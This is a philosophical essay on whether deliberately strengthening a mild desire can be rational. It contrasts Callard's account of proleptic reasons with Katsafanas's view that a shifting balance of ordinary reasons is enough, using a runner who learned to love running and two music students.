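# Deepening a Mild Desire: Whether It Can Be Rational, and What It Implies for the Stability of Values

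## The runner who came to love running

To deepen a desire is to deliberately strengthen an existing desire or turn it into a desire for something for its own sake. People do this with music, wine, exercise and religion. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational and, if so, why. The difficulty is that a person has to choose by what she cares about at the time, but she is choosing to care about something differently. Much of the recent discussion starts from *Aspiration* (2018), in which the philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people work to acquire new values. One of the most useful examples comes from a sceptical review of the book.

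In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) recalls a time when he detested running but wanted to enjoy it. He liked that long runs let him clear his mind and attend only to what was immediate, got him outdoors, and challenged him, but he wanted to stop at every moment of a run. So he deliberately tried to make himself enjoy running, and to want the running as well as the things that came with it. After a while he came to "love the process itself".

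Along the way, running went from grueling to almost effortless. The runner also began to enjoy features of it that he had not noticed before, such as feeling various pains and holding to his course despite them, and having a sense of control over his fatigue.

This is a short recollection of a single success, so it doesn't show how often people who try the same thing succeed. But it is small enough to analyze in detail, which is an advantage over larger cases such as religious conversion or becoming a parent.

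### What the runner wanted

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention, or learning from reward. On the first theory, the runner wanted to run from the beginning, since he kept doing it. It is much less clear that he did if desire is a disposition to take pleasure in the thing desired.

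Katsafanas calls his early desire "mild" and his later one strong. By the usual measure, the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if she could satisfy only one and all else were equal. Burdman, in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that no single measure is enough. A desire can be strong in how intensely it feels, how highly the person values its object, how strongly it motivates her to act, how long it persists against discouragement, and how often it comes back to mind. It can also be strong in some of these ways and weak in others. Burdman's professional athletes go on wanting to compete through years of training and strict diets, so their desire is strong in its persistence, however intensely they feel it on a given day.

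By this standard, the early runner's desire to run was mild in feeling but less mild in persistence, since it lasted through many unpleasant miles. Some of that persistence, though, may have come from his desires for air, quiet and difficulty, and running may have been only a means to them. Burdman's account covers only things that people want for their own sake, and it is doubtful that running was one of them at the start.

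The object of the runner's desire changed as well as its strength. A desire for an activity *for its own sake* is one that would remain if the side benefits disappeared. Someone can have such a desire and other motives too. A father can want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep, and the mature runner can love running and still be glad of the fresh air. If he would still want to run on a treadmill in a basement, though perhaps less than in a park, then at least part of what he wants is the running.

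Fresh air is what Katsafanas calls an *extraneous* feature of running, a good that comes with the activity but can be had without it, for instance by sitting on a bench. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* recounts a well-known example in which the philosopher makes the same distinction. An adult offers an uninterested child candy to play chess, and more candy for winning. As long as the child wants only candy, the child has every reason to cheat. In time the child may come to enjoy the particular skills that chess calls for, and from then on winning by cheating is a kind of loss. MacIntyre calls the candy an external good, because there are many other ways to get it, and the enjoyment of those skills an internal good, because only chess provides it.

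Challenge is harder to classify than some other items on the runner's list. It is extraneous to running in the sense that many pastimes offer a challenge. But only running offers the challenge of continuing to run when one's legs are tired, and a person who likes that challenge already likes something in the activity itself. Katsafanas writes that extraneous features supported his early desire "almost entirely", and much of the dispute depends on the word "almost".

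He also wanted to enjoy running and to want to run. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. Pomona College's course notes on his 1971 paper describe his example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take it. The doctor wants to have the desire but doesn't want it to make him act, whereas the runner wanted a love of running to be what made him go running.

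The last two terms are *reason* and *balance of reasons*. A *reason* for acting is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" it. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. The *balance of reasons* is, loosely, the sum of what counts for and against an act, for a given agent at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) lists several objections to picturing reasons as weights on a scale, including that they may not simply add up and that their force may vary with the context. For example, cold rain is a reason for most people to stay at home, but it may be a reason for a man in search of a challenge to go out.

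Philosophers also disagree about how far reasons depend on desires. On the view that descends from David Hume, a person has a reason to do something only if it serves one of her desires. If that is right, someone who changes her desires also changes her reasons, and the runner was changing the standard by which he judged his runs.

### Changes that happen and changes made on purpose

Desires can come and go without deliberate effort. Katsafanas once had strong desires to play in sandboxes and, somewhat later, to drive fast cars, and he lost both without trying to. Callard (2018), in her book chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, makes the same distinction when she contrasts a value that a person has worked to acquire with "an ulcer or an inheritance". A desire that fades or grows this way may call for an explanation, but it makes no sense to ask whether the person was rational to bring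 about the change, because she didn't.

The chess player falls somewhere between. The child plays on purpose, to get candy, and comes to love chess without ever having aimed to, though the adult may well have aimed at it. So a desire can deepen by accident even when the activity is fully deliberate. Suppose two people run the same route at the same pace every day for a year, one to lose weight and the other to become someone who loves running. Even if both end up loving it, only the second is deepening a desire in the sense that matters for the dispute.

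Even for the second runner, the change is only partly something she does. Nobody can come to love running just by deciding to. Katsafanas could decide to run, and he could run with the aim of coming to like it. The drop in effort then happened to him through repetition, much as his loss of interest in sandboxes had happened through growing up. Falling asleep is similar, since a person can lie down in the dark on purpose but can't make sleep come. The deepening is intentional because he ran in order to bring it about.

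### Three questions about the same runner

Someone who asks whether all this was rational could be asking about the individual runs or about the project of coming to love running. They might also ask how it could have happened at all, which may not be a question about either the runs or the project.

A single run in the bad early days was rational if the clear head, the air and the challenge outweighed the misery. It would have been just as rational for someone with no interest in ever enjoying running, like many people who exercise for their health, so it didn't have to be part of an effort to change one's desires.

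The runner's aim of coming to love running needs reasons of its own, and Katsafanas does not say why he wanted to enjoy it. An obvious reason is that someone who loves running will find it easier to keep getting the air and the quiet. His second-order desire was then instrumental, a means to something else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests second-order desires typically are. For example, a man who wants not to act on his urge to yell at a drunken reveler usually wants this because he would rather not have rocks thrown at his window. But if ease was all the runner wanted, a pleasanter way of getting the same benefits, such as a long walk, would have done as well or better, and he would have had little reason to insist on learning to love running.

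It can also be rational to want to love running when a particular run is not rational, and vice versa. Someone with a sprained ankle may be sensible to want to love running but foolish to run today. A runner who knows they have an addictive streak may be unwise to want to love running, even if every run is worth it for the fresh air.

*What explains the change in the desire* is a question about causes, and its answer need not include anything that counts in favour of the change. A blow to the head, for example, could in principle make a person love running. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed that people come to desire new things for their own sake by association. An infant wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, and if his mother's presence regularly comes just before them, he comes to want her presence for its own sake. Something similar might happen to a man whose runs regularly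 end in a clear head. Reasoning plays no part in this process, though a person could have excellent reasons for putting himself through it. Michael Smith gives reasoning a larger role, proposing that the belief that one would want something if one were rational tends by itself to produce the desire for it. On this view, the desire's origin is closely connected to its rationality. Smith's critics reply that a desire produced this way may only be a desire to be rational, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the inside.

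Philosophers who write about reasons usually distinguish between reasons that favour an act, reasons the agent acts on, and reasons that explain the act. One consideration need not play all three roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, but he acts on her supposed infidelity, and his belief in it explains why he kills her. In the runner's case, fresh air favours a run and may be what he runs for, but it does not by itself explain why a man who hated running stopped hating it.

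The confusion usually comes from the word "explain". Callard writes that the desire a person currently has "cannot explain the deepening or intensification of that desire". If this is a claim about causes, one can reply that desires deepen and disappear all the time and that no special theory is needed. Katsafanas sees this and reads her more charitably, as holding that the current desire cannot explain why it would be *rational* to try to deepen it. An answer to that claim would have to show not only that trained legs hurt less, but also how this change bears on what the runner had reason to do, and when.

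Deepening a desire can affect whether an agent's values stay stable. People sometimes choose something they do not much want, knowing that they will want it once they have chosen it. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child and became devoted to it once the child arrived. An agent that can rationally change what it wants may or may not end up with desires that fit its original values. Katsafanas got the result he had hoped for, but a man who took up running for the fresh air and now misses family weddings for marathons may have become someone his earlier self would not have approved of, a change philosophers call value drift.

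There are four main positions on whether the runner's values changed and, if so, how the change can be rational. Callard holds, as she did in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), that working toward a value one cannot yet fully appreciate requires a special "proleptic" reason, based on anticipating that value. Katsafanas replies that the ordinary reasons a person has at each moment are enough, as long as their balance shifts over time. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, thinks that the person already has some acquaintance with what is good about the thing, and that this acquaintance motivates her to continue. On a view more common in economics, the runner's underlying taste never changed, and he only got better at enjoying running.

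## The view that deepening a desire needs a forward-looking reason

Callard's argument starts from a limit on what a desire can explain. If a woman drinks a glass of water because she is thirsty, her thirst explains the drinking. If she eats salted nuts to become thirstier, her thirst doesn't explain why she eats them, and if anything it is a reason not to. She must want something else, perhaps to enjoy a cold beer more. Callard thinks a person who works at wanting music more is in much the same position, except that she has no separate goal, like enjoying the beer, to explain her effort.

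In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A desire explains why a person pursues the things that would satisfy it. Someone with a mild desire for music has a reason to listen to some music.
2. Making a desire stronger is not a way of satisfying it. A little music is enough to satisfy a mild desire for music.
3. So the desire she has now can't explain why it would be rational to work at desiring music more.
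4. Her other present desires can't explain it either. Some are desires for something other than music, which would make sense of a different project, and the rest depend on her mild desire for music.
5. So if the work is rational, she is acting on a reason that her present desires don't supply.

The first three steps come from a short passage of *Aspiration* that Katsafanas quotes. They are not enough on their own, because the woman with the nuts is rational, and a desire other than thirst explains what she does. So Callard has to defend the fourth step by considering the other motives a person might have for this sort of work.

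The second step may also seem open to a counterexample. A man who is curious about the Ottoman Empire reads a book about it and ends up more curious, and his original curiosity surely contributed to the change. But that curiosity explains why he read the book, and its growth was a side effect. Callard is talking about someone who reads in order to become more curious. She also limits her claim to the present desire "considered in abstraction from its aspirational (proleptic) component". So she can allow that a real person's desire for music already includes an aspiration to something more, but she holds that this aspiration needs its own explanation.

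In the 2018 interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)*, on Conversations with Tyler, Callard presents the difficulty as a paradox. Someone who signs up for a music appreciation class might say she is taking it because music is valuable, but if she could already see that value, she would hardly need the class. It seems to follow that nobody should ever try to get interested in anything new, because she would need the interest first to have a reason. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, connects this with a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, and Callard agrees. The puzzle is that a person can't inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he doesn't know, because he wouldn't know how to start.

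### Two students in a music class

Callard's main example involves two students, whom Katsafanas names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade in music appreciation and doesn't mind getting one without learning what is good about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting it that didn't also bring her closer to loving music. If the teacher offered to give everyone an A and cancel the listening assignments, Brad would be delighted and Jane would be disappointed.

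Jane does not love music yet. She promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and she daydreams about walking into a concert hall able to appreciate what she is about to hear. Another passage in Callard's book, which Wolfson quotes, describes an aspiring listener who arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so she can't back out and see a movie, and who pinches herself to stay awake. People who already love music don't have to do these things. Jane also can't explain, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get out of the class.

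On a given evening, then, Jane's motives may look no loftier than Brad's, since he is listening for a grade and she for chocolate. She also resembles MacIntyre's chess-playing child, except that she bribes herself, and does so because she wants to become someone who doesn't need the bribe.

Callard calls what Jane is doing *aspiration*, which means rational work toward acquiring a value that one does not yet fully grasp.

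### One reason with two sides

According to Callard, if Jane says she is listening to tonight's symphony because music is valuable for its own sake, she is pretending to love it more than she does, and if she says she wants a good grade, she is presenting herself as being like Brad. Callard also denies that Jane has both reasons, in the way that a man might go to the store both for milk and for exercise. A person who had both reasons in full would already love music, so it would be odd for her to take a class in how to appreciate it.

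Callard's solution is that Jane has a single reason with two "faces". The *proximate* face consists of things that appeal to Jane now, such as the grade. The *distal* face reflects the person she is trying to become, and only that person can see it fully. Callard calls such a reason *proleptic*, meaning anticipatory. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, she says that when a person like Jane cites the value of music, her words will be "a little bit hollow", and she won't be able to say much more if asked. The proximate face is easier to describe and "a little more embarrassing". Jane may admire some of the people in the class, hope that others will like her more, or fantasize about a richer life with classical music in it.

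The two sides don't simply add up in Jane's case, because each depends on the other to motivate her as it does now. If the man's refrigerator turns out to be full of milk, he still has a reason to walk to the store, though a weaker one. But if Jane loses the grade, the chocolate and the daydreams, her faint enjoyment of music probably won't keep her in the class. If she keeps all of those and loses the prospect of loving music, she no longer wants the class. This describes Jane well, but it is less clear that it calls for a new kind of reason. Katsafanas replies that plenty of ordinary reasons combine without simply adding up.

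Crockett (2023), in *The Role of Positive and Negative Moral Comparisons in Aspirational Projects*, quotes a definition on which a person with a proleptic reason grasps "in an incomplete and anticipatory way" the reason she will act on once she has succeeded. So Jane's reason is an early, incomplete version of a music lover's, and over the years she comes to grasp it better. Crockett suggests that comparing oneself with an admirable person can supply such a reason, because it helps one imagine living by different ideals. Jane might get hers from watching a friend listen to music.

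According to Callard, Jane's present thoughts and desires can cause her to sit down and listen, as with anyone else. Her future self doesn't reach back in time to move her, but we need to refer to that later self to judge whether those thoughts and desires are succeeding or failing. Similarly, a child's attempts to say "spaghetti" have their causes in the child, but whether they are right depends on a pronunciation the child hasn't mastered.

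On most accounts of self-change, a person's current values determine what she ought to become. Callard reverses this order, and her aspirant "looks up to" the self she is trying to create. If Callard is right, we cannot show that a change in values went wrong just by pointing out that the person's earlier values would not have endorsed it, because those values may have been the ones that needed correcting.

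The runner fits the pattern fairly well. The proximate side of his reason would be the fresh air, the clear head and the challenge. The distal side would be what he later found in running, such as the satisfaction of holding his course through pain, which he could not have cited at the start. If he would have been just as happy to get the air and the quiet on a park bench, he was more like Brad. But he says he was trying to want running itself, which puts him closer to Jane.

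### The more familiar reasons that might do instead

If some ordinary reason could account for Jane's work, nobody would need proleptic ones. *Proleptic Reasons* holds that none can.

The simplest candidate is a reason to pursue a means to something one already wants. People go to medical school to get a stable career, or join gyms to protect their health, hoping that they will come to like exercise. They may well end up with new values, but Callard does not count them as aspirants, because they can already say what they are after. When such a project is large, she calls it *ambition*. A review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the same distinction with someone who takes a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes. He is trying to change his desires, but for the sake of something else he already wants. If Jane's reason were of this kind, she would differ from Brad only in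 having a longer plan.

Jane's choice also conflicts with decision theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, which recommends whatever option best satisfies one's current preferences, given how likely each outcome is. A student like Jane, who enjoys psychology and is bored by symphonies, would get more of what she now wants from another psychology course. Callard concludes that the theory leaves something out, rather than that Jane is irrational, because when so many apparently sensible people break a rule in one part of life, the rule may be wrong. How convincing this is depends on how many people are like Jane. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard’s “Aspiration”*, doubts that people typically change through deliberate self-transformation, and suspects that philosophers, who tend to be reflective about their own choices, overestimate how common it is.

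A second-order desire is a more promising candidate. Jane already wants to want music more, and taking the class is a good way to satisfy that desire. The runner had the same kind of desire. Callard, whom Wolfson quotes, asks why Jane has it. Callard thinks the answer is "once again the intrinsic value of music", and Jane's appreciation of that is "quite weak". If so, the second-order desire has only that weak appreciation to support it. Jane might want to love music for some other reason, such as to impress her friends, but then she is back to pursuing a means to something she already wants.

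This is probably the most important of Callard's rejections, and it depends on a debatable assumption, that a desire to appreciate something can't be much stronger than one's present appreciation of it. A woman who never met her grandfather and has seen only one photograph of him may badly want to know what he was like. Wolfson points out that being in a poor position to appreciate something is different from caring little about it. If Jane could strongly desire to love music while enjoying it only faintly, that desire might give her the reason she needs after all.

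Perhaps Jane's other values commit her to valuing music, whether or not she enjoys it. Callard considers a feminist who realizes that, given her convictions, she ought to care about a form of political activism that doesn't interest her. The feminist can judge that she *ought* to value the activism and still be indifferent to it. More generally, Callard argues that a person can endorse only what she already values, so endorsement by itself can't give her a new value. The feminist could then make herself care about the activism, but Callard would call that self-cultivation, in which a person gives herself a preference whose worth she already appreciates.

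Another possibility is that Jane has a vague goal and is filling in the details. Someone may want a pleasant evening without knowing whether it will involve dinner or a film. Perhaps Jane similarly wants a richer life and happens to pursue it through music. Callard answers that a person with a vague goal can judge for herself how things are going, as she can when she wants a pleasant evening. Jane can't tell whether she is hearing what there is to hear in a symphony, so she has to rely on her teacher's assessment. This answer works better for music than for running, since a runner needs nobody to tell him that he has begun to enjoy himself. Wolfson suggests that the need for a teacher depends more on the activity than on the learner's motives. Someone learning to write ancient Greek needs a tutor to mark the exercises even if she is only doing it to get ahead.

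The last candidate is pretense. Thomason gives the example of a person who wants to like yoga and pretends to feel relaxed while feeling confused and uncomfortable. In time she may come to feel what she pretended to feel. Callard allows that special kinds of pretending may have a place in aspiration, but she insists that "pretending is different from trying". One way to explain the difference is that pretending succeeds when it is convincing, whereas someone who is trying to enjoy yoga hasn't succeeded until she enjoys it.

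Thomason accepts the distinction between trying and pretending but doubts that people can reliably apply it, even to themselves. Early on, it can be hard for people to know whether they are starting to feel relaxed or just telling themselves so, and their friends may be no better at judging. This doesn't show that trying and pretending are the same, but it is awkward for Callard's claim, in the Conversations with Tyler interview, that people can't aspire to something without knowing that they do. She has also written, in a sentence Thomason quotes, that people often "simply find" that they have been aspiring for a while. The two statements are compatible if she means only that there was no moment of decision, but a person who can't tell aspiring from pretending would still be a problem for the claim in the interview.

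### Reasons that present desires cannot reach

If Callard is right, *internalism* about reasons is false. Internalism is the widely held view that what a person has reason to do depends on the conclusions she could reach by sound reasoning from her present desires. In the best-known version, by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, the starting point includes a person's loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction as well as her desires in the narrow sense. The reasoning can include imagining what an option would be like and correcting one's mistakes. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because he would not want to if he knew what it was.

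*Proleptic Reasons* argues that even so, learning to value something in a new way does not satisfy the values one already has, and that proleptic reasons are therefore not internal. Callard's book adds the example of Satisfied Sue and Aspiring Anne, who enjoy music to exactly the same degree. Sue is content with how much she wants to listen to music, while Anne aspires to appreciate it more. Callard says that only Anne has a reason to take a music appreciation class. But she argues that there is no rational route from the mild liking they share to the reason a true music lover has, "no matter how loosely we hold the reins" on what counts as deliberation. Imagination won't help, because if Anne could imagine everything that is good about music, she would have little left to learn.

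Wolfson replies on the internalist's behalf that Anne is dissatisfied and Sue isn't, and that dissatisfaction belongs in Williams's broad starting point. The internalist can therefore agree that only Anne has a reason to take the class, and can explain why.

Callard could answer that a reason to get rid of one's dissatisfaction is not the same as a reason to learn about music. A pill that made Anne as complacent as Sue would remove her dissatisfaction faster than any class, but she would presumably refuse to take it. The internalist should then say that Anne is dissatisfied with how little she gets from music, so only getting more from music would satisfy her. But this is very close to saying that Anne wants to want music more, and Callard has already asked where a desire like that gets its force. The argument over internalism therefore depends largely on the earlier argument over second-order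 desires. If a desire to appreciate music can have more force than one's present appreciation of it, Anne's case does not threaten Williams's internalism.

Wolfson also asks what the distal side of the reason adds if the chocolate and the grade are what get the student to listen. Philosophers who believe in reasons outside a person's motives usually want them for criticizing people who fail to act on them, and this student is already doing what she supposedly has reason to do. The natural reply is that the distal side affects what she would refuse, such as an empty A, but her disposition to refuse it is a fact about her now, and an internalist will want to count it among her present motives.

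### How an aspirant can be irrational

A person could excuse anything by appealing to a reason they can't fully see. Someone who had spent ten years failing to enjoy opera could say that the point would become clear later. Callard therefore needs to show that aspirants can still be criticized.

Callard's first case is Alcibiades, the ambitious young politician of Plato's *Symposium*. When Socrates talks to him, he is ashamed of how he lives, but as soon as he gets away he goes back to his old habits. Callard thinks he is pursuing both honor and wisdom, and that his irrationality consists in his "culpable failure to aspire sufficiently". Wolfson objects that pursuing two goals that can't be combined is an ordinary mistake, and that a new form of rationality should come with new forms of irrationality. Wolfson seems right about the inconsistency itself, which Alcibiades could have removed by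 giving up either philosophy or politics. But Callard thinks he should have kept going with philosophy, and to reach that conclusion one has to appeal to the value he had only begun to see.

Other people are not aspirants at all. Callard concedes that a person with no grasp of the value she is after is only "flailing". Her example is Sydney Carton, from Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, who can't concretely imagine what it would be like to be different.

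She also came to think that people count as aspiring only if what they are moving toward is in fact good. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, she explains that she began the book believing that people could aspire to something bad. But whenever she tried to describe someone aspiring to be a gangster, the story could equally well be about an ambitious man who wanted what gangsters have. Thomason finds her view too moralistic and brings up the rock band Motörhead, whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. The band could work toward that by turning up its amplifiers and practicing to play faster, and there may well be something good about that goal, though it would take some effort to say what.

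Under this condition, someone who works hard at loving a worthless thing has no proleptic reason to do so, even if they feel just as Jane feels. The condition also limits how much protection Callard's account can offer against value drift. A man who gradually turns himself into a gangster is not an aspirant by her definition, but classifying him this way doesn't prevent the change.

Criticism of people who are pursuing something good depends on their progress. Callard writes that at some point it becomes fitting either to urge an aspirant on or to tell her to "give up, this isn't working for you". She goes on to explain, in a passage quoted by the blog DemystifySci, that a person learns from such remarks whether she has a proleptic reason. The people in a position to make them have the relevant expertise and know the aspirant, and they judge from her work so far whether she is capable of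 finishing. A coach might reasonably tell a runner to give up if the runner still hated every minute after three years. This test is usable because it relies on evidence available before the end. But it means that two people with the same hopes and effort may have reason to do different things because one has more aptitude.

Callard does not think such criticism is appropriate from the beginning, when aspiration may be "tenuous enough to be immune to rational critique". Aspiration starts as something like a wish or a hope, and people don't usually call each other's cherished hopes irrational. She also grants that the aspirant does not start the process herself. A person would have no reason to seek out something she did not appreciate at all, so her first contact with it has to come from elsewhere, often from parents, teachers or friends.

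These are large concessions. The paradox was that one seems to need an interest in something before one can have a reason to become interested in it, and Callard more or less accepts this for the very first step. Upbringing and luck provide the first glimpse, and proleptic reasons come in afterward. Wolfson suggests that the internalist may be able to explain the later steps too, since by the time it makes sense to tell someone to try harder, her desire may have grown strong enough to give her ordinary reasons to continue.

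Proleptic reasons are then needed mainly when a person has more than a hope but does not yet want the thing enough to keep going for its own sake. For the runner, this was the period of bad early runs. Callard's account applies to him only if the fresh air, the clear head and the challenge were not enough to make it rational for him to keep trying.

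## The view that present reasons are enough if their balance shifts

Katsafanas thinks present reasons are enough. He accepts that people set out to acquire new values, but he doubts that this raises any puzzle that ordinary accounts of reasons can't handle. In his 2021 review, part of a symposium on Callard's book in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, he objects to explaining a long project by a single desire, to inventing a new category for reasons that don't simply add up, and to treating an incomplete grasp of one's goal as unusual.

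### A long project has many desires behind it

Katsafanas grants that a mild desire to run, taken alone, gives nobody a reason to strengthen it. But he questions why this matters, since almost nothing that people do has only one desire behind it, and it isn't clear how to count desires. When he eats a salad for lunch, he may be acting on a desire for salad, or on separate desires for something crunchy, something satisfying and something healthy, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose between these descriptions. If the runner's desire to run can't explain his project, the explanation may have left out most of what he wanted.

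Katsafanas makes a related point about one of Callard's examples, a medical student who has only a sketchy idea of what being a doctor involves. Over several years she goes to classes, reads, gives shots and talks to colleagues. Her goal of becoming a doctor is related to all of this, but it doesn't explain why she gives a particular patient a particular shot. He finds it artificial to treat those years as one action and then look for the single reason she performs it.

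Callard can accept much of this, since she has already considered a person's other desires and concluded that they would make sense only of a different project. Katsafanas therefore has to show that the other things the runner wanted gave him a reason to do what he did, not only that he wanted them.

It also seems reasonable to ask for a reason for a long project as a whole. A father whose daughter is about to spend many years and a lot of money on medical school may want to know why she wants to be a doctor. Her reasons for attending each lecture would not satisfy him.

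### Reasons that combine without adding up

Callard thinks that a music student's interest in music and her interest in a grade form a single two-sided reason, partly because neither is simply added to the other. Katsafanas replies that the same is true of many familiar reasons. A masochist, for example, wants both pain and pleasure. Mentioning only the pain would suggest that he wants pain as such, and mentioning only the pleasure would make him sound like everybody else. But nobody concludes that he acts on a special, two-sided kind of reason.

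Katsafanas's other example is a skilled athlete who wants to win against opponents who might beat him. He could make the game difficult by tying his shoes together or putting rocks in his socks, and he could win by playing against children, but neither would satisfy him. He wants an opponent who is hard but possible to beat, which is not a mysterious thing to want.

These examples show that reasons often fail to add up and that this alone doesn't call for a new category. But the athlete differs from the student in knowing what it is to struggle and to win, and he could probably describe his ideal opponent in detail. Callard writes that the student's reason is double "because she herself is in transition", and the student can't yet say much about what she is moving toward. If her reason is special, it is because of this limit on what she can see.

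### Knowing only roughly what one is after

Katsafanas answers that hardly anybody sees their goals clearly. A man quarreling with a friend knows they are arguing about who is at fault, but he may not know how much of his argument comes from jealousy or an old resentment. Someone who campaigns for limits on immigration may believe he is defending his country's status, while other people see economic anxiety or racism. Both are acting intentionally. On the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's account, as Katsafanas presents it, a person acts intentionally if she can give some rudimentary description of what she is doing and why.

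A music student can easily do that. She can say that music seems valuable to her, that she can't explain why, and that she is trying to find out. She can also point to people she respects who love music. Callard writes that we can know such a value only after coming into contact with it, and Katsafanas thinks this is true only if knowing requires a great deal.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, gives what may be her best example of not knowing what you are looking for. A good shopper knows what she needs before she enters the store, but college students can't, because they go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting. They aren't small children, though, and nobody else should decide what their lives are about. Katsafanas could accept all of this. A student might sign up for art history because a friend came back from it talking about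 nothing else. That is an ordinary reason to take the class, even if the student has no idea what the friend sees in it.

However, the appeal to Anscombe proves less than Katsafanas needs, because her test is for whether an act is intentional, while Callard asks whether the project is *rational*. A man who bets his savings on a horse because he likes its name can say exactly what he is doing and why, but his bet is still irrational.

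The point about people one respects is more useful, because if several people with good judgment love something, that is evidence that it is worth loving, and a person can weigh this evidence before she loves it herself. Katsafanas observes that Callard's aspirants always have such people to learn from, and that Callard doesn't seem to discuss anyone who tries to appreciate something nobody else values. Such a person would also be a problem for Katsafanas, because she would lack one of the ordinary reasons he relies on.

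### A shifting balance in numbers

Katsafanas explains his change by saying that at first he had "sufficient but not overwhelming reason" to run. Running then became easier, and he began to enjoy things about it that he hadn't noticed before, until he had overwhelming reason to run. "The running is rational at each instant", he writes, although what makes it rational changes.

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. A positive number counts in favor of going for a run, a negative number counts against it, and staying at home counts as zero.

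| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Being outdoors | +2 | +2 |
| Clear mind | +3 | +3 |
| Challenge | +2 | +2 |
| Discomfort | −6 | −1 |
| Control over fatigue | 0 | +2 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+8** |
| **Total without outdoors, clear mind and challenge** | **−6** | **+1** |

The runner has reason to go out at both stages, and he doesn't need a reason that he can't fully grasp at either one. The last row leaves out the three extraneous features. If running had offered him none of them in the early days, he would have been much better off at home. Later he would still have had some reason to run without them, which is one way to say that he had come to want running for itself.

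Challenge is hard to classify. If it counts as part of running, the last row becomes −4 and +3, but the conclusion is the same.

A person can want something in the activity itself even if the number in the last row is negative. For example, a runner might get joy worth +2 from her stride and have knee pain worth −3. She wants the joy, even though she would not run for it alone.

The timing of each change also matters. Suppose that partway through, discomfort has fallen to −3 and control over fatigue has reached +1. The total is already +5, but without the three extraneous features it is still −2. The runner by then has a strong reason to run and probably looks forward to it, though he would not yet do it on a treadmill in a basement. So some of what feels like a growing love of running in the first months may just be the usual benefits outweighing the discomfort by more as the discomfort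 shrinks.

Adding the numbers up is a simplification, as Katsafanas's own examples show. The mature runner enjoys holding his course *despite* various pains. A pill that took away his last bit of discomfort would remove the −1, but it would probably also remove much of the +2. Similarly, as running gets easier, it may stop being a challenge unless he runs farther or faster. This doesn't undermine Katsafanas's explanation, which requires only that the balance shift in favor of running, not that anyone could calculate it by addition.

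### Evenings when the balance is against running

On a dark, wet evening, being outdoors may be no pleasure. The early total is then −1, and the runner has more reason to stay at home. Since he had only one point to spare, this would happen often in his first winter. If he stayed in every time, he might never become fit enough for the discomfort to fall. So we can't say that running was rational at each instant, at least if the table lists all his reasons.

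Katsafanas could reply that the table omits the fact that every run is also training. Suppose that discomfort falls with the number of runs completed, and that the runner has a fixed number of evenings for running over the next few years. If he skips tonight, he will be one run behind on every later evening. Leaving out control over fatigue, which he hasn't experienced yet, a late run is worth +6 to him and an early one +1, so he loses 5 points in total by being one run behind. He loses 1 point by going out tonight. Going out is therefore worth it as long as he thinks the chance that running will get easier for him is better than one in five.

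This reason looks ahead, but it is not proleptic. The runner knows perfectly well what it would be like to hurt less.

Such a calculation is less motivating when the sofa is warm and it is raining. The 5 points are spread over hundreds of later runs, and he will never notice the difference in any one of them. He may need a resolution that evening.

Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's view that a resolution is a pair of intentions. A man who resolves to run three times a week intends to run and also intends not to let that intention be deflected. He makes the resolution because he expects to have desires and beliefs later that he doesn't want to act on. The second intention keeps him from reconsidering, so he puts on his shoes without asking whether tonight's run is worth it. It doesn't give him a new reason to run. If it did, people could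 give themselves reasons to do anything just by deciding to do it, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

Holton thinks this is often wise because temptation affects judgment. He discusses experiments in which children could ring a bell to get a sweet immediately. On his interpretation, the children focus on the sweet, feel a strong urge to ring, realize that they will probably give in, and then come to think ringing is better. A runner who sits down on the sofa to reconsider his evening may go through something similar.

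Sticking to a resolution is not always rational. Under Holton's guidelines, it makes sense not to reconsider when one faces the temptation the resolution was meant to overcome, or when one's judgment is worse than it was when one made the resolution. It makes sense to reconsider when the original reasons no longer apply, when circumstances are importantly different from what one expected, or when one made an important mistake. Anyone who resolves in September to run through the winter knows about rain in November, so rain is no reason to reconsider, but a sprained ankle is. A man who finds that he gets no pleasure from being outdoors for four months is somewhere in between, and he should probably reconsider.

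The philosopher Alida Liberman doubts that Holton's second intention can keep a person from reconsidering. If a warm sofa makes him think he has good reason not to run, it should also make him think he has equally good reason to reconsider whether to run. She would replace the second intention with a *desire* not to reconsider, supported by the person's wish to be someone who carries out his plans.

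Bruxvoort replies that temptation can weaken this desire as well. It makes some reasons vivid and others easy to lose sight of, and the wish to be an effective person may be among those that fade. Besides, effective people don't keep every resolution. Athletes who obsessively follow a training plan are likely to end up injured or burned out. She also cites the philosopher Sarah Paul, who describes the state of mind that Holton recommends as "bordering on bad faith", since the runner has to be aware that staying in now looks better to him and still see no open question about what to do.

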